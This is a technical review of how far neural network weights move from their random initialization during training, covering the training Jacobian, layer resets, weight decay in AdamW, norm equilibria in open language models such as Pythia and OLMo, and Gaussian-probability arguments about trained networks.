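Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks with four hidden layers of equal width on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using SGD with batches of 64 images. They varied the width and the number of training examples. The stopping rules, given in Nagarajan's *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), matter because a network that trains longer can move farther. With cross-entropy, training stopped once the correct class's output exceeded every other output by at least 10 on 99 percent of the training images. With squared error, it stopped when the loss fell below 0.001 on MNIST or 0.02 on CIFAR-10.

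As the width grew, the distance the weights moved stayed about the same or fell. In some runs it rose slightly at very large widths, roughly as the logarithm of the width. The pattern was similar for both data sets, for both losses, and for both true and random labels.

The initial length, by contrast, grows with width. With Xavier initialization, 784 inputs and ten outputs, such a network starts with a length of about 22 at width 100 and about 77 at width 1600. If training moves both networks the same distance, the wider one moves 29 percent as far relative to its initial length. We can't tell from these measurements whether the networks were lazy, because theory predicts that the distance stays constant with width for hidden matrices that learn features and falls for lazy ones.

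The distance grew with the number of training examples, m, typically between m^0.25 and m^0.4, so ten times as many examples made it 1.8 to 2.5 times as long. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's bound for the lazy regime grows at least as fast as √m, which is a factor of at least about 3.2 for the same increase in examples.

Networks also moved farther when trained on wrong labels. Nagarajan and Kolter randomized some of the labels on images from two MNIST classes. The distance rose with the share of randomized labels, and more steeply for larger training sets. This suggests that memorizing arbitrary labels takes more movement than learning a real pattern. But they stopped these runs at a loss of 0.1, about a tenth of the initial value, so the networks had not fully memorized the labels.

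Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the short distances help explain why wide networks generalize. For networks with linear units, they proved that the complexity of the class of weight vectors within a distance r of the start does not depend on width. But their bound grows like (r + 1)^D for D layers, which is a factor of 100,000 for five layers and a distance of 9. They left open whether a similar result holds for ReLU networks.

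A more recent measurement covers much wider networks. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 to 262,144 units to tell the digit 1 from 7. They multiplied the distance each hidden unit's incoming weights had moved by the size of its output weight, then added up the products. This sum barely changed with width, and it was much smaller than the same sum computed with the full lengths of the incoming weight vectors instead of the distances moved.

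Their sum can be small, though, even when the Euclidean distance is large, if the units that move most have small output weights. The task was also easy, and training stopped once the training error fell below 0.1 or after 20 passes through the data.

It is unclear how well these numbers carry over to other training methods. The exponents of 0.25 to 0.4, for example, come from SGD with a few learning rates and may not hold for Adam. In *Position*, a paper on fragile measures of generalization, Shuofeng Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, on small images of clothes. They computed the path norm, which multiplies weights along every route through the network. With small training sets, lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from about 0.1 to at least 100,000, while the error on new images barely changed. The path norm also kept changing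 after the network had classified every training image correctly. It measures the size of the weights rather than their distance from the start, so these results only suggest that the distance might also depend on the training method.

Networks move fastest at the beginning of training. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, followed ResNet-20, which has 272,000 weights, through the first 4000 of about 64,000 steps on CIFAR-10. During the first ten steps, the gradients were very large, the distance from the initial weights rose rapidly and many weights changed sign. The movement then gradually slowed, while accuracy rose to 55 percent by step 400 and almost 80 percent by step 2000.

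*Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if a language model's weights have moved only a small fraction of their initial length, statistics of the raw weights mostly reflect the initialization, even when the model is learning.

### The training Jacobian

The distance moved is a single number, so we can't tell from it which features of the initial weights survive training. In *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) computed the derivative of every final weight with respect to every initial weight. This matrix, the training Jacobian, describes how a tiny change to the initial weights changes the final weights.

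Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is x²/2, so y has no effect. Gradient descent with very small steps, run for a time of 3, shrinks x to 5 percent of its initial value and doesn't change y. Shifting the starting point by 0.01 along x therefore shifts the endpoint by only 0.0005, while the same shift along y shifts the endpoint by the full 0.01. The singular values of the training Jacobian are thus 0.05 and 1. Where the loss curves downwards, nearby starting points move apart, and the singular value is greater than 1.

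Belrose and Scherlis mainly used a network with one hidden layer of 64 units and 4810 weights in total. They trained it on tiny images of digits until the training loss was close to zero. Its singular values fell into three main groups:

- About 500 were greater than 1, some by orders of magnitude. Training magnifies changes in these directions, which they call chaotic.
- About 3000 were extremely close to 1. They call these directions the bulk.
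- About 750 were less than 1, so training partly cancels changes in these directions.

When the initial weights were changed along a bulk direction, the trained weights differed by almost the same amount in almost the same direction. For one representative bulk direction, this held even for changes of length 1000, although the whole initial weight vector of such a network has a length of only around 10 under common initialization schemes. The simplest example of a bulk direction is a weight attached to a pixel that is blank in every training image, since that weight receives no gradient.

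They tested whether the bulk affects behaviour by moving the trained weights a distance of 1 along each direction and comparing the network's predictions before and after. On ordinary test images, moves in the bulk had almost no effect on the predictions, while moves in the other directions had a noticeable one. On images of random noise, moves in the bulk had about as much effect as the others. Moves in the bulk also had a far larger effect on test images with inverted colours than on the originals.

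The bulk depends mainly on the training images. Networks with different random starts had similar bulks, and so did networks trained with shuffled labels, but training on random noise left very few singular values near 1. When Belrose and Scherlis let the weights move only within the bulk, the network needed around 4000 directions to learn. It learned about as well as usual when the weights could move only outside the bulk.

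In roughly 3000 directions, which hardly affect the task, the trained weights are still close to their random initial values. Two such networks can give nearly the same answers on ordinary images but different answers on strange ones, because training left these random values nearly unchanged.

This supports the idea that chance can decide behaviour that training does not constrain. But the behaviour here was a classifier's response to noise and inverted digits. The experiment gives no evidence that leftover randomness can produce anything organized, such as the pursuit of a goal, which would presumably require many weights to work together.

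The experiment is also very small. Belrose and Scherlis repeated part of it with LeNet-5, which has 61,706 weights, and again most singular values were very close to 1. The Jacobian had 3.8 billion entries, and finding its singular values took hundreds of days of processor time. They did not find the corresponding directions, so they could not test how these affect behaviour. For a model with a billion weights, the Jacobian would have 10^18 entries. A language model also trains on far more varied data, which may leave a smaller share of directions free.

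A typical change to the initial weights lies partly outside the bulk. If 500 of 4810 directions are chaotic, a change to a single weight has, on average, about 10 percent of its squared length in them, and training magnifies that part. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) showed the consequences by training a ResNet-20 and a slightly changed copy on CIFAR-10, using exactly the same sequence of batches. Changing one weight at the start was enough to send the two networks to different minima, with a region of higher loss on the straight line between them.

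This sensitivity dropped sharply after only 0.5 percent of training, and after half of training only changes of about 10 percent of the initialization scale still separated the networks. The separated networks reached similar accuracy, but their hidden activations differed, and reordering the units of one to match the other did not remove the region of higher loss between them. Changing a single initial weight can therefore lead to a different trained network.

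### Resetting a layer or drawing it again

Two random draws are usually about equally good as starting points, but they are not equally good as replacements for part of a trained network. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST. Without retraining the network, they then replaced the weights of one layer at a time with either its initial values or fresh values from the same distribution.

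Replacing any layer's weights with fresh random values reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. Resetting the first layer to its own initial values also ruined the network, but resetting any other layer this way did almost no harm. The old and new random values had the same distribution and almost exactly the same length, but the other layers had trained alongside the old values and depended on them.

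A layer's length and the distribution of its weights don't determine whether it works with the layers around it. Suppose a small network has two hidden units. The first passes on an input a, the second passes on an input b, and the output is a − b. Swapping the two units' incoming weights leaves the layer's length and the distribution of its weights unchanged, but the output becomes b − a. Swapping the output weights as well would restore the original function.

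The upper layers tolerated resets better in wider networks and less well on CIFAR-10, which is harder than MNIST. In VGG networks, the lower layers were again the sensitive ones. ResNets were different, because each residual block adds its output to a signal that also bypasses the block. Many blocks tolerated fresh values as well as their old ones, possibly because the bypassing signal dominates. Zhang and colleagues also trained ResNets with most of the blocks frozen at their initial values or removed altogether. These are some of the error rates on new images:

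| Data and network | Normal | One block reset (average) | Blocks frozen from the start | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-152 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ResNet-152 did better with frozen random blocks than without them. The trained layers had evidently learned to use the random ones, so a layer that tolerates a reset can still be useful.

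An MNIST network with five hidden layers tolerated resetting any single layer above the first to its initial values, but resetting all of those layers at once seriously damaged it. Resetting every other layer worked much better, so about half of the layers could be reset together.

The distance a layer had moved did not reliably predict whether it could be reset. Zhang and colleagues found no obvious relation between the two in the MNIST network. In VGG-16, the layers that tolerated resets had moved shorter Euclidean distances. The relation was weak in ResNet-50 and became unclear with weight decay and batch normalization. With both added, some layers of the CIFAR-10 network were farther from their initial values after one pass through the data than at the end of training, so the final distance can understate how far a layer moved during training.

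In the speech-recognition models of *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021), resetting a layer to its initial weights typically gave only slightly fewer errors than giving it new random weights. Larger models had more layers that tolerated new random weights. How much trained layers depend on their particular initial weights seems to vary with the network's architecture and size.

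### Shuffling the weights

Shuffling the weights within a layer preserves the layer's length and the exact distribution of its values. If the weights average about zero, the shuffled layer is roughly as far from the original as a second random draw would be.

Frankle and colleagues tried this early in the training of ResNet-20, using sparse sub-networks, in which damage is easier to see. To make one, they trained the full network, deleted the smallest 20 percent of its weights, returned the rest to their values at an early step, and repeated. Once retrained, sub-networks returned to their step 500 values could match the full network even with 16.8 percent of the weights left. Those returned to their initial values did worse.

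They then shuffled the weights from step 500 or step 2000 within each layer before training the sub-network further, and it did no better than one that started from the original initial weights. The shuffle wiped out the benefit of the early training but kept each layer's length and set of values the same, so layer lengths and a histogram of the weights would not show the damage. For the same reason, a trained network that looks like a random draw by both measures may still contain an arrangement of weights that random draws almost never produce.

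Some of the damage came from the size of the change. Adding random noise to the weights from step 500 also removed the benefit once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.5 to 1 times that of the initial weights. Across all the kinds of change tested, larger changes generally led to lower accuracy, with correlations of −0.67 at step 500 and −0.73 at step 2000.

But the size of a change to the weights did not fully explain its effect. Frankle and colleagues took the weights at step 500 and restored either their signs or their magnitudes to the initial values. Restoring the signs preserved part of the benefit, while restoring the magnitudes removed all of it, even though the two changes were of similar size, with standard deviations of 0.033 and 0.042.

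The useful arrangement of weights came from the training data but did not require the correct labels. Frankle and colleagues first trained some networks to recognize how far an image had been rotated, which needs no human labels. Forty passes through the data on this task gave sub-networks about as good a starting point as 500 steps (1.25 passes) of ordinary training. Training on random labels for up to ten passes gave no benefit, and longer training reduced accuracy.

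## What remains of the initial weights after long training with weight decay?

Most of the networks measured so far were small, and many trained only briefly. Large language models often train for hundreds of thousands of steps, usually with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If the run is long enough and the decay strong enough, almost none of the initial weight vector remains in the final one. The initial weights can still affect where training ends, because they influenced the updates that replaced them.

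### How fast the initial weights fade

The usual optimizer for large language models is AdamW, a version of Adam with decoupled weight decay, meaning that the decay acts directly on the weights instead of passing through the gradient. At each step, AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, and then adds an update based on recent gradients. After many steps,

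final weights = f × initial weights + the sum of all the updates, each partly faded,

where f is the product of the factors 1 − ηλ over all steps. Since each ηλ is tiny, f is close to exp(−λ × the sum of the learning rates).

Suppose the learning rate peaks at 0.0003 and averages half of that over 500,000 steps, and the weight decay λ is 0.1. The learning rates add up to 75, so f, the fraction of the initial weight that remains, is about exp(−0.1 × 75), or 0.0006. A weight that started at 0.02 contributes only about 0.00001 to its own final value.

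Old updates fade in the same way. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) describes the weights as a moving average of updates with a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps, or about 33,000 steps at the peak rate in this example. An update from one timescale ago counts 37 percent as much as a new one, and an update from five timescales ago counts less than 1 percent as much. In the paper's experiments with image classifiers and a small language model, the best timescale, measured in passes through the training data, stayed roughly constant across data set sizes. Well-tuned runs with the same number of passes should therefore retain a similar fraction of their initial weights.

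Some well-known models keep much more of their initial weights than the one in the example. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, reports that the Pythia family of open language models trained for 143,000 steps with λ = 0.01. Peak learning rates ranged from 0.001 for the smallest of the five models Ding studied to 0.00012 for the largest. If the rate averaged half its peak, f was about 0.49 for the smallest and 0.92 for the largest.

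The embedding matrix in these models, which holds a vector for each token, includes padding rows for tokens that never occur in the training data. These rows receive no gradient, so they only shrink under weight decay. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared the rows at the start and end of training in three models and found that their directions matched to within 0.005 degrees. The amount of shrinkage also helped them find a difference between two versions of the training software. The rows had shrunk more in runs with the newer version because the learning rate, summed over its schedule, was about 6 percent higher.

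Weight decay would also shrink leftover random values like those that affected the answers of Belrose and Scherlis's digit classifier on strange images. After a long run with f = 0.0006, such values would be too small to have much effect unless later layers amplified them.

### Why the start still matters

A small f means the initial weights contribute almost nothing directly, but they may still have determined which updates training made. Suppose a model has a single weight w and the loss (w² − 1)², with minima at 1 and −1. With λ = 0.1 and small steps, training from 0.1 ends near 0.99, and training from −0.1 ends near −0.99. Once f has fallen to 0.0006, the starting value contributes only 0.00006 in magnitude to the final weight, but it determined which minimum training reached.

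An accident in the Pythia project shows how indirect this influence can be. Its developers released three variants of the 160-million-weight model that were supposed to differ from the original only in their initial weights. Tang and colleagues found that the random matrices did differ at step 0, by about √2 times their length, as expected for independent draws in high dimension. But by step 1, exact copies of the original model's weights had replaced them. The discarded weights could then affect training only through Adam's running averages, which still included one gradient computed at those weights. By the end of training, the variants were about as far from the original as models that had started from the same weights but seen the data in a different order.

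That one gradient may not explain the whole separation, because small rounding differences between computers can also grow during training. But the result fits an experiment by Kwok and colleagues, in which changing a single initial weight led to a different trained network.

Trained models can also have something in common because they started from the same initial weights. Tang and colleagues studied subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a preference from another through apparently unrelated data. They trained a teacher model to prefer a certain animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on these. They counted how often the student favoured the animal more than every control student did.

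| What teacher and student shared (Pythia) | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

In Pythia, sharing initial weights helped much more than sharing the order of the data. The same experiment with OLMo, another open model family, showed no such advantage, as students that shared only their initial weights with the teacher beat every control in 37 percent of runs, the same rate as students that shared neither the weights nor the training text. The Pythia result also doesn't show whether the influence was direct or indirect, because f was still about 0.65 for models of this size.

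### The length that the optimizer sets

Weight decay does not shrink the whole weight vector to nothing, because updates keep adding length. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, calculate where the two effects balance by treating training as a random walk. With AdamW, each gradient eventually moves a typical weight by about η, so for a matrix with N weights it contributes a move of length η√N. If that move is perpendicular to the current weights, it adds η²N to their squared length. Weight decay removes a fraction 2ηλ of the squared length at each step. The gains and losses are equal when

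length = √(ηN/(2λ)),

which makes the typical size of a weight √(η/(2λ)). The initial length does not appear in the formula.

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix with a peak learning rate of η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the balance point is a typical weight of 0.039, or a length of 159. With s = 0.02, the matrix starts at a length of 81.9 with a spread of only 0.014, so training moves it far outside its original thin shell. The balance point falls with the learning rate, to a length of about 50 at a tenth of the peak rate. The matrix would take a long time to reach that length, because the excess in squared length shrinks to 37 percent of its value every 170,000 steps at that rate, compared with every 17,000 steps at the peak rate.

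The matrix keeps turning after its length has settled. At the peak learning rate in this example, with Adam's usual momentum setting, it should turn about 0.1 degrees per step. Kosson and colleagues measured the turning in an image classifier and a modified version of GPT-2, and most layers settled at the predicted speed. In their small translation model, the decay was so weak that training ended long before the weights reached a balance. In their runs with a falling learning rate, some weights lost this balance towards the end because they could not shrink quickly enough.

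*OPEN-1B* (2026), a detailed record of one language model's training run, describes a similar change. The lengths of the query and key matrices, which determine how much attention each token gives to others, grew until the model had processed 120 to 180 billion tokens. Weight decay then kept them from growing further. The length of the output matrix peaked near 100 billion tokens and then shrank.

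### When a change of length changes the function

Rescaling a matrix just before a normalization layer doesn't change the network's output, so the loss is constant along the line from the origin through the matrix, and the gradient is perpendicular to that line. Without weight decay, plain gradient descent can therefore only make the matrix longer. For example, a perpendicular step of length 3 takes a matrix from length 4 to length 5. Later steps turn the matrix less because it is longer.

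Wang and Aitchison prove a related result for networks whose output doesn't depend on the scale of their weights. Doubling the initial weights and the learning rate, halving the weight decay and adjusting one small constant in AdamW leaves the function the network computes unchanged at every step of training. The initial length of the weights therefore matters only relative to the size of the first updates.

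Transformers are only partly insensitive to the scale of their weights. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) found that weights grew during the training of transformer language models, including the pretraining of T5. Attention turns a score for each position into a share of the total. Scores of 2 and 1 give shares of 73 and 27 percent, but multiplying both scores by 10 gives the first position 99.995 percent. Larger weights can therefore push attention towards all-or-nothing choices. Merrill and colleagues found that some attention heads then focus on a few positions, while others average over all of them, and that this averaging allows the network to count.

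### Optimizers that fix the length

Some recent optimizers keep the length or another norm of each matrix constant, so weight decay has no growth in the norm to offset. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes MuonH, a version of the Muon optimizer that rescales each hidden matrix to its initial Frobenius norm after every update. The embeddings still train with ordinary AdamW.

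A matrix trained with MuonH stays at its initial distance from the origin, but its direction can still change. Suppose every update is perpendicular to the current matrix and 1 percent as long. Rescaling after each update then multiplies the old matrix by 1/√(1 + 0.01²), or about 0.99995. After 100,000 steps, 0.7 percent of the initial matrix remains. If the updates were unrelated to the initial matrix, the final matrix would be almost perpendicular to it and about as far from it as a second random draw.

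*Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) presents two optimizers, MuonSphere and the Spectral Sphere Optimizer, that fix the spectral norm instead. The Frobenius norm can still change. A square random matrix of width 4096 and Frobenius norm 64 has a largest singular value of about 2. If all the other singular values grew to 2, the spectral norm would stay the same but the Frobenius norm would double to 128.

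Ordinary Muon with weight decay sets only an upper limit on a weight matrix's spectral norm. Each update has a spectral norm of at most η, and the decay removes a fraction ηλ of the matrix, so the spectral norm cannot grow once it reaches 1/λ. In a small example in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025), singular values that started above this limit quickly fell below it and stayed there. With λ = 0.1 the limit is 10, so a 4096 by 4096 matrix could have a length of up to 640.

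The benefit of weight decay does not seem to come from changing the length of the weights. Kosson and colleagues built a version of AdamW that fixes the length of each unit's incoming weights and rotates them at the predicted speed. A GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.18 with both this version and ordinary AdamW, and 3.21 with weight decay switched off. Results for image classifiers were also close. For the translation model that had never reached its balance, the new version did badly until they retuned the decay.

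### Lengths and angles in open language models

Ding measured the typical size of the weights in five Pythia models before and after training. For the matrices that write the result of attention into the residual stream, it grew by 43 to 678 percent. We can estimate the angle between the initial and final matrices by assuming that the sum of the updates is perpendicular to the initial matrix. The cosine of the angle is then f, the fraction of the initial weights that remains after weight decay, divided by the growth factor.

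| Model | Estimated f | Final size of weights relative to initial | Estimated angle from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.49 | 1.4 | 70° |
| Pythia-160M | 0.65 | 2.9 | 77° |
| Pythia-410M | 0.81 | 7.8 | 84° |
| Pythia-1B | 0.81 | 7.7 | 84° |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.92 | 5.9 | 81° |

Even where f is close to 1, the accumulated updates are larger than what remains of the initial weights. A matrix that ends 7.7 times as long as it began must have moved at least 6.7 times its initial length, whatever the angle between its initial and final directions. By comparison, two random draws are only 1.4 times their length apart. The theoretical estimate of a few percent movement applies to the early part of training and is not useful for predicting where these matrices end up.

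The matrices that write into the residual stream grew so much partly because they started small. In the 6.9B model, the weights of the matrices that read from the stream were initially 8 times as large. After training, the ratio was only about 1.3 for attention and 1.1 for the feed-forward layers, so little remained of the initial difference. In the 70M model, the attention output weights peaked near step 10,000 and then shrank by 46 percent, while in the 6.9B model they were still growing at the last checkpoint. This fits the training settings, since the smallest model had the highest learning rate and so the shortest weight-decay timescale.

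The balance formula gives only a rough idea of the final size. Within Pythia, the size of the weights tended to rise with √(η/λ), but the weights of OLMo-1-7B and OLMo-2-7B differed in size by a factor of five despite having the same published learning rate and decay. In all 12 models Ding compared, the weights were smaller than the formula gives at the peak learning rate, by factors of about 2 to 13. Part of the gap is probably because the learning rate fell during training and the weights were still growing when it ended.

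Measured angles from the start are available mainly for individual matrices, not for whole weight vectors. Ding reports low cosine similarity between the initial and final feed-forward and attention output matrices of Pythia, in line with the estimates above. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, averaged the cosine over the vectors for individual tokens:

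| Model and step | Input embeddings | Output embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, step 20,000 | 0.87 (30°) | 0.56 (56°) |
| OLMo-7B, step 50,000 | 0.75 (41°) | 0.38 (68°) |
| Pythia-1B, end of training | 0.32 (71°) | 0.21 (78°) |

The output embeddings turned faster, especially early on. Lopardo and colleagues attribute this to the embeddings' direct connection to the loss. The OLMo figures come from early in training, so they probably understate the final angles.

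Angles for a whole network can be misleading because some parameters start at fixed values. *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (Singh, He and colleagues, 2024) reports a cosine of 0.374 between two fresh random draws of ResNet-50 and attributes it to the gains, which all start at one. In the same paper, weight decay lowered the average cosine between pairs of checkpoints from a training run from 0.931 to 0.764, so the network's direction changed more with decay. With decay but no momentum, the average was 0.901. A likely reason is that a momentum of 0.9 makes decay act about ten times as strongly in ordinary SGD. By the formula for f, about 19 percent of the initial weights would remain in this run without momentum, and less than a ten-millionth with it.

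### Why a bell curve does not mean a random draw

A histogram of the weights in a trained language model often looks like the bell curve they started from. Ding fitted a curve to the sizes of the weights in each matrix, leaving out the largest and smallest 10 percent. For Gaussian weights, the fitted curve has a shape value of about 1.20. In 12 models from seven families, the median shape values for the feed-forward layers were all between 1.186 and 1.204.

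The Pythia matrices kept their bell shape while moving a long way, so this resemblance does not show that the weights stayed where they were. The shape may persist because each final weight is a sum of many small updates, and such sums tend towards a bell curve even when training, rather than chance, determines the updates.

The match is also incomplete. Query and key matrices had lower shape values, down to a median of 0.76 in one OLMo model. A few weights were far larger than the curve predicts. The largest in Pythia-70M was 14 times the 99th-percentile size, and the fitted curve gives a weight that large a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵. The 2023 QLoRA paper introduced a compressed weight format that is optimal if weights are Gaussian, but Ding cites later measurements on thirty networks that found heavier tails.

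Frankle and colleagues' shuffling experiments showed that the position of each weight matters. A histogram doesn't record position, so we could learn little about what a matrix does from even a perfect bell curve. Suppose every row of a 4096 by 4096 matrix is the same Gaussian vector with variance 1/4096. The matrix's histogram is a bell curve and its length is about 64, as for an independent random draw. But all 4096 units compute the same thing, and the largest singular value is also about 64, instead of about 2. Testing each unit's weights separately for normality would miss this, because every row would pass.

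Singular values reveal some of this hidden structure. Suppose we take an independent random matrix of the same size and add a rank-one matrix with a singular value of 10. The typical weight grows by only 1.2 percent, which is hard to see in a histogram, but the largest singular value rises from 2 to about 10.1, far above the others. Ding cites a 2022 random-matrix analysis by Thamm, Staats and Rosenow that found this kind of pattern in trained networks: most singular values behaved like those of a random matrix, and the exceptions were mostly at the edges of the range.

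Singular values also leave out information. Rotating a matrix's inputs changes which inputs it responds to but not its singular values, and singular values can't show how the matrix fits with the layers before and after it. In several Qwen models, Ding found an unusual number of very small weights in the early feed-forward layers. In a block he examined closely, many of them belonged to the same suppressed channels, which ran through the rows of two matrices and the columns of a third. The histogram showed the excess of small weights, but finding this pattern required looking at their positions.

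### Treating weights as part structure, part randomness

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, propose describing trained weights by both the learned pattern and the apparently random rest. Their reason is practical, since they calculate a network's average output over random inputs from its weights, without running any inputs through it. For random fully connected networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of their method were about 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling inputs.

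Their guarantees assume weights drawn independently from a Gaussian, so the method would not work well throughout training. For partly trained networks, they suggest splitting the weights into a structured component, which training selects to give a low loss, and a random component. The idea comes from mathematics, where Terence Tao has described a similar division. They leave the details to future work, so there is no tested procedure yet for making the split.

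The split would not cleanly separate the updates from the initial weights, because updates contain noise from the random choice of training examples, and the learned part of a network may rely on some of its initial random values. After a long run with f = 0.0006, nearly all of the random component would have to come from the updates, and its statistics might differ from those of the initialization distribution. Wu and colleagues expect that finding the structure in a trained network will probably require its training history, not just its final weights.

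## Does a short distance from the start make the trained network a probable draw?

In theory and in many small experiments, wide networks fit their data after their weights have moved by only a few percent of their initial length. The trained network therefore ends up close to its starting point in the thin shell, where nearly all random draws fall. This doesn't make it a probable draw, because solutions can lie close to almost every random start and still have almost no chance of being drawn.

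### A thousand constraints on a million weights

Suppose a linear model has a million weights, each drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, so a typical starting point is 1000 from the origin. The model is trained on 1000 examples whose input vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the target for each example is zero. The output for each example is the component of the weight vector along that example's input vector, so the outputs start as independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1.

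The nearest exact solution sets these 1000 components to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It is about √1000, or 31.6, from the start, which is about 3 percent of the radius. The length of the weight vector drops from about 1000 to 999.5. This change is smaller than the shell's spread of 0.71, so the solution still lies on the shell.

To guess and check, we need some tolerance, so we accept any draw whose outputs are all within 0.1 of zero. A single output falls in that range with probability of about 0.0797, and all 1000 do with probability 0.0797^1000, or about 10^−1099.

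The distance is short but the probability is tiny because distances combine by Pythagoras' theorem, while probabilities multiply. With one constraint, the solution is about 1 away and the probability is 0.08. With 100 constraints, the distance is only 10, but the probability is 10^−110.

Adding weights shortens the relative distance without making a solution any more probable. If the model had a billion weights and the same number of examples, the nearest solution would still be about 32 away, which would be 0.1 percent of the radius. The probability of drawing a solution at random would still be 10^−1099.

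This tiny probability rules out only the claim that training resembles an unconditional draw. Gradient descent on this model brings the 1000 outputs to zero and leaves the other 999,000 components unchanged, so they remain independent Gaussian numbers. The trained weights therefore have exactly the distribution of a draw conditioned on fitting the data.

### What distance can prove

A long distance is more informative than a short one, because if most random starts are far from every solution, the solutions must be improbable. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality makes this precise. Borell and, independently, Sudakov and Tsirelson proved it in the early 1970s, according to Latała's survey *On Some Inequalities for Gaussian Measures*.

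Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below x. Suppose a set of weight vectors has initialization measure Φ(a). By the inequality, the points within a distance t of the set have measure at least Φ(a + t), where t is in standard deviations of a single weight. Suppose also that half of all starts lie farther than r from the set. The points within r then have measure at most 1/2, so Φ(a + r) is at most 1/2 and a is at most −r. The measure of the set is therefore at most Φ(−r).

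This limit falls quickly as r grows, from 0.16 for r = 1 to about 10⁻²³ for r = 10 and about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ for r = 100. In the linear model, a typical start is 29.2 from the nearest point where all outputs are within 0.1 of zero, which is slightly closer than the nearest exact solution. At that distance, the limit is about 10⁻¹⁸⁶. The limit holds, but the true probability is more than 900 orders of magnitude smaller.

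| Tolerance for each output | Typical distance to the nearest solution | Limit from the inequality | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3 | 10^−34 | 10^−166 |
| 0.1 | 29.2 | 10^−186 | 10^−1099 |
| 0.001 | 31.6 | 10^−219 | 10^−3098 |
| 0 | 31.6 | 10^−219 | 0 |

Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 barely changes the distance, but it divides the probability by about 10^1999. The inequality doesn't reflect this drop because it has to hold for the most probable set at a given distance, which is a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary). A half-space constrains the weights in only one direction, while the low-loss set in the example constrains them in a thousand.

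A short distance from the start sets no lower limit on the probability. The weight vectors whose first weight is zero form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the full space. About 95 percent of random starts are within 2 of this hyperplane, yet a random draw lands on it with probability zero. The half-space where the first weight is positive is also within 2 of most starts, and a random draw lands in it with probability one half.

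Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied the same inequality to images instead of weights, and in the opposite direction. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a CIFAR-10 photograph, which consists of 3072 numbers. The noisy copies are typically 5.54 from the original. If a classifier misclassifies 1 percent of them, at least half of the noisy copies must be within 0.23 of an image that it misclassifies. The measured distances for the five classifiers they studied were close to this limit, because the regions of misclassified images looked much like half-spaces. We have no reason to expect the low-loss set of a network with many training examples to have that shape.

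Applying the inequality to a real network requires the distance from the start to the nearest solution. The distance that training moved the weights is only an upper limit on this, since training may have missed a closer solution. In the lazy regime, the shortest-path theorems can supply the missing distance. The inequality measures distance in standard deviations of the initial weights, not as a fraction of their total length. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix whose weights start with a standard deviation of 1/64, a move of 1 is only 1.6 percent of the length but 64 standard deviations. If half of all starts had to move at least that far to reach a solution, the solutions would have a probability of at most 10^−892.

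### The cost of leaving the shell

A trained network can also be improbable because its weight vector is too long. With a million weights and s = 1, a layer 10 percent farther from the origin than the shell has about 10^41,393 times the volume of an equally thick layer at the shell's radius, but the Gaussian density there is lower by a factor of about 10^45,601. Here the drop in density outweighs the gain in volume, and a vector at least 10 percent longer than typical has a probability of about 10^−4200. Even an excess of 1 percent has a probability of only about 10^−45.

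The improbability of a given relative change in length grows exponentially with the number of weights. If a vector becomes c times as long as a typical draw, each weight multiplies the probability of its length by about c × exp(−(c² − 1)/2). For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, twice the typical length is about 10^5,900,000 times less likely than the typical length. At 7.7 times the initial length, as in some matrices of Pythia-1B, the probability falls by almost 12 orders of magnitude per weight.

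Weights far outside the shell are improbable, but the behaviour they produce is improbable only if weights with a smaller norm can't also produce it. In a ReLU network without biases, for example, scaling down all the weights of a classifier far outside the shell gives one on the shell that makes exactly the same classifications.

### Measuring local volume

No formula gives the probability of drawing a network similar to an actual trained one, but Scherlis and Belrose developed a way to estimate it. They start from the trained weights, called the anchor, and measure how far the weights can move in random directions before the network's behaviour changes. The network's local volume is the probability that a random initialization lands in the region within those distances.

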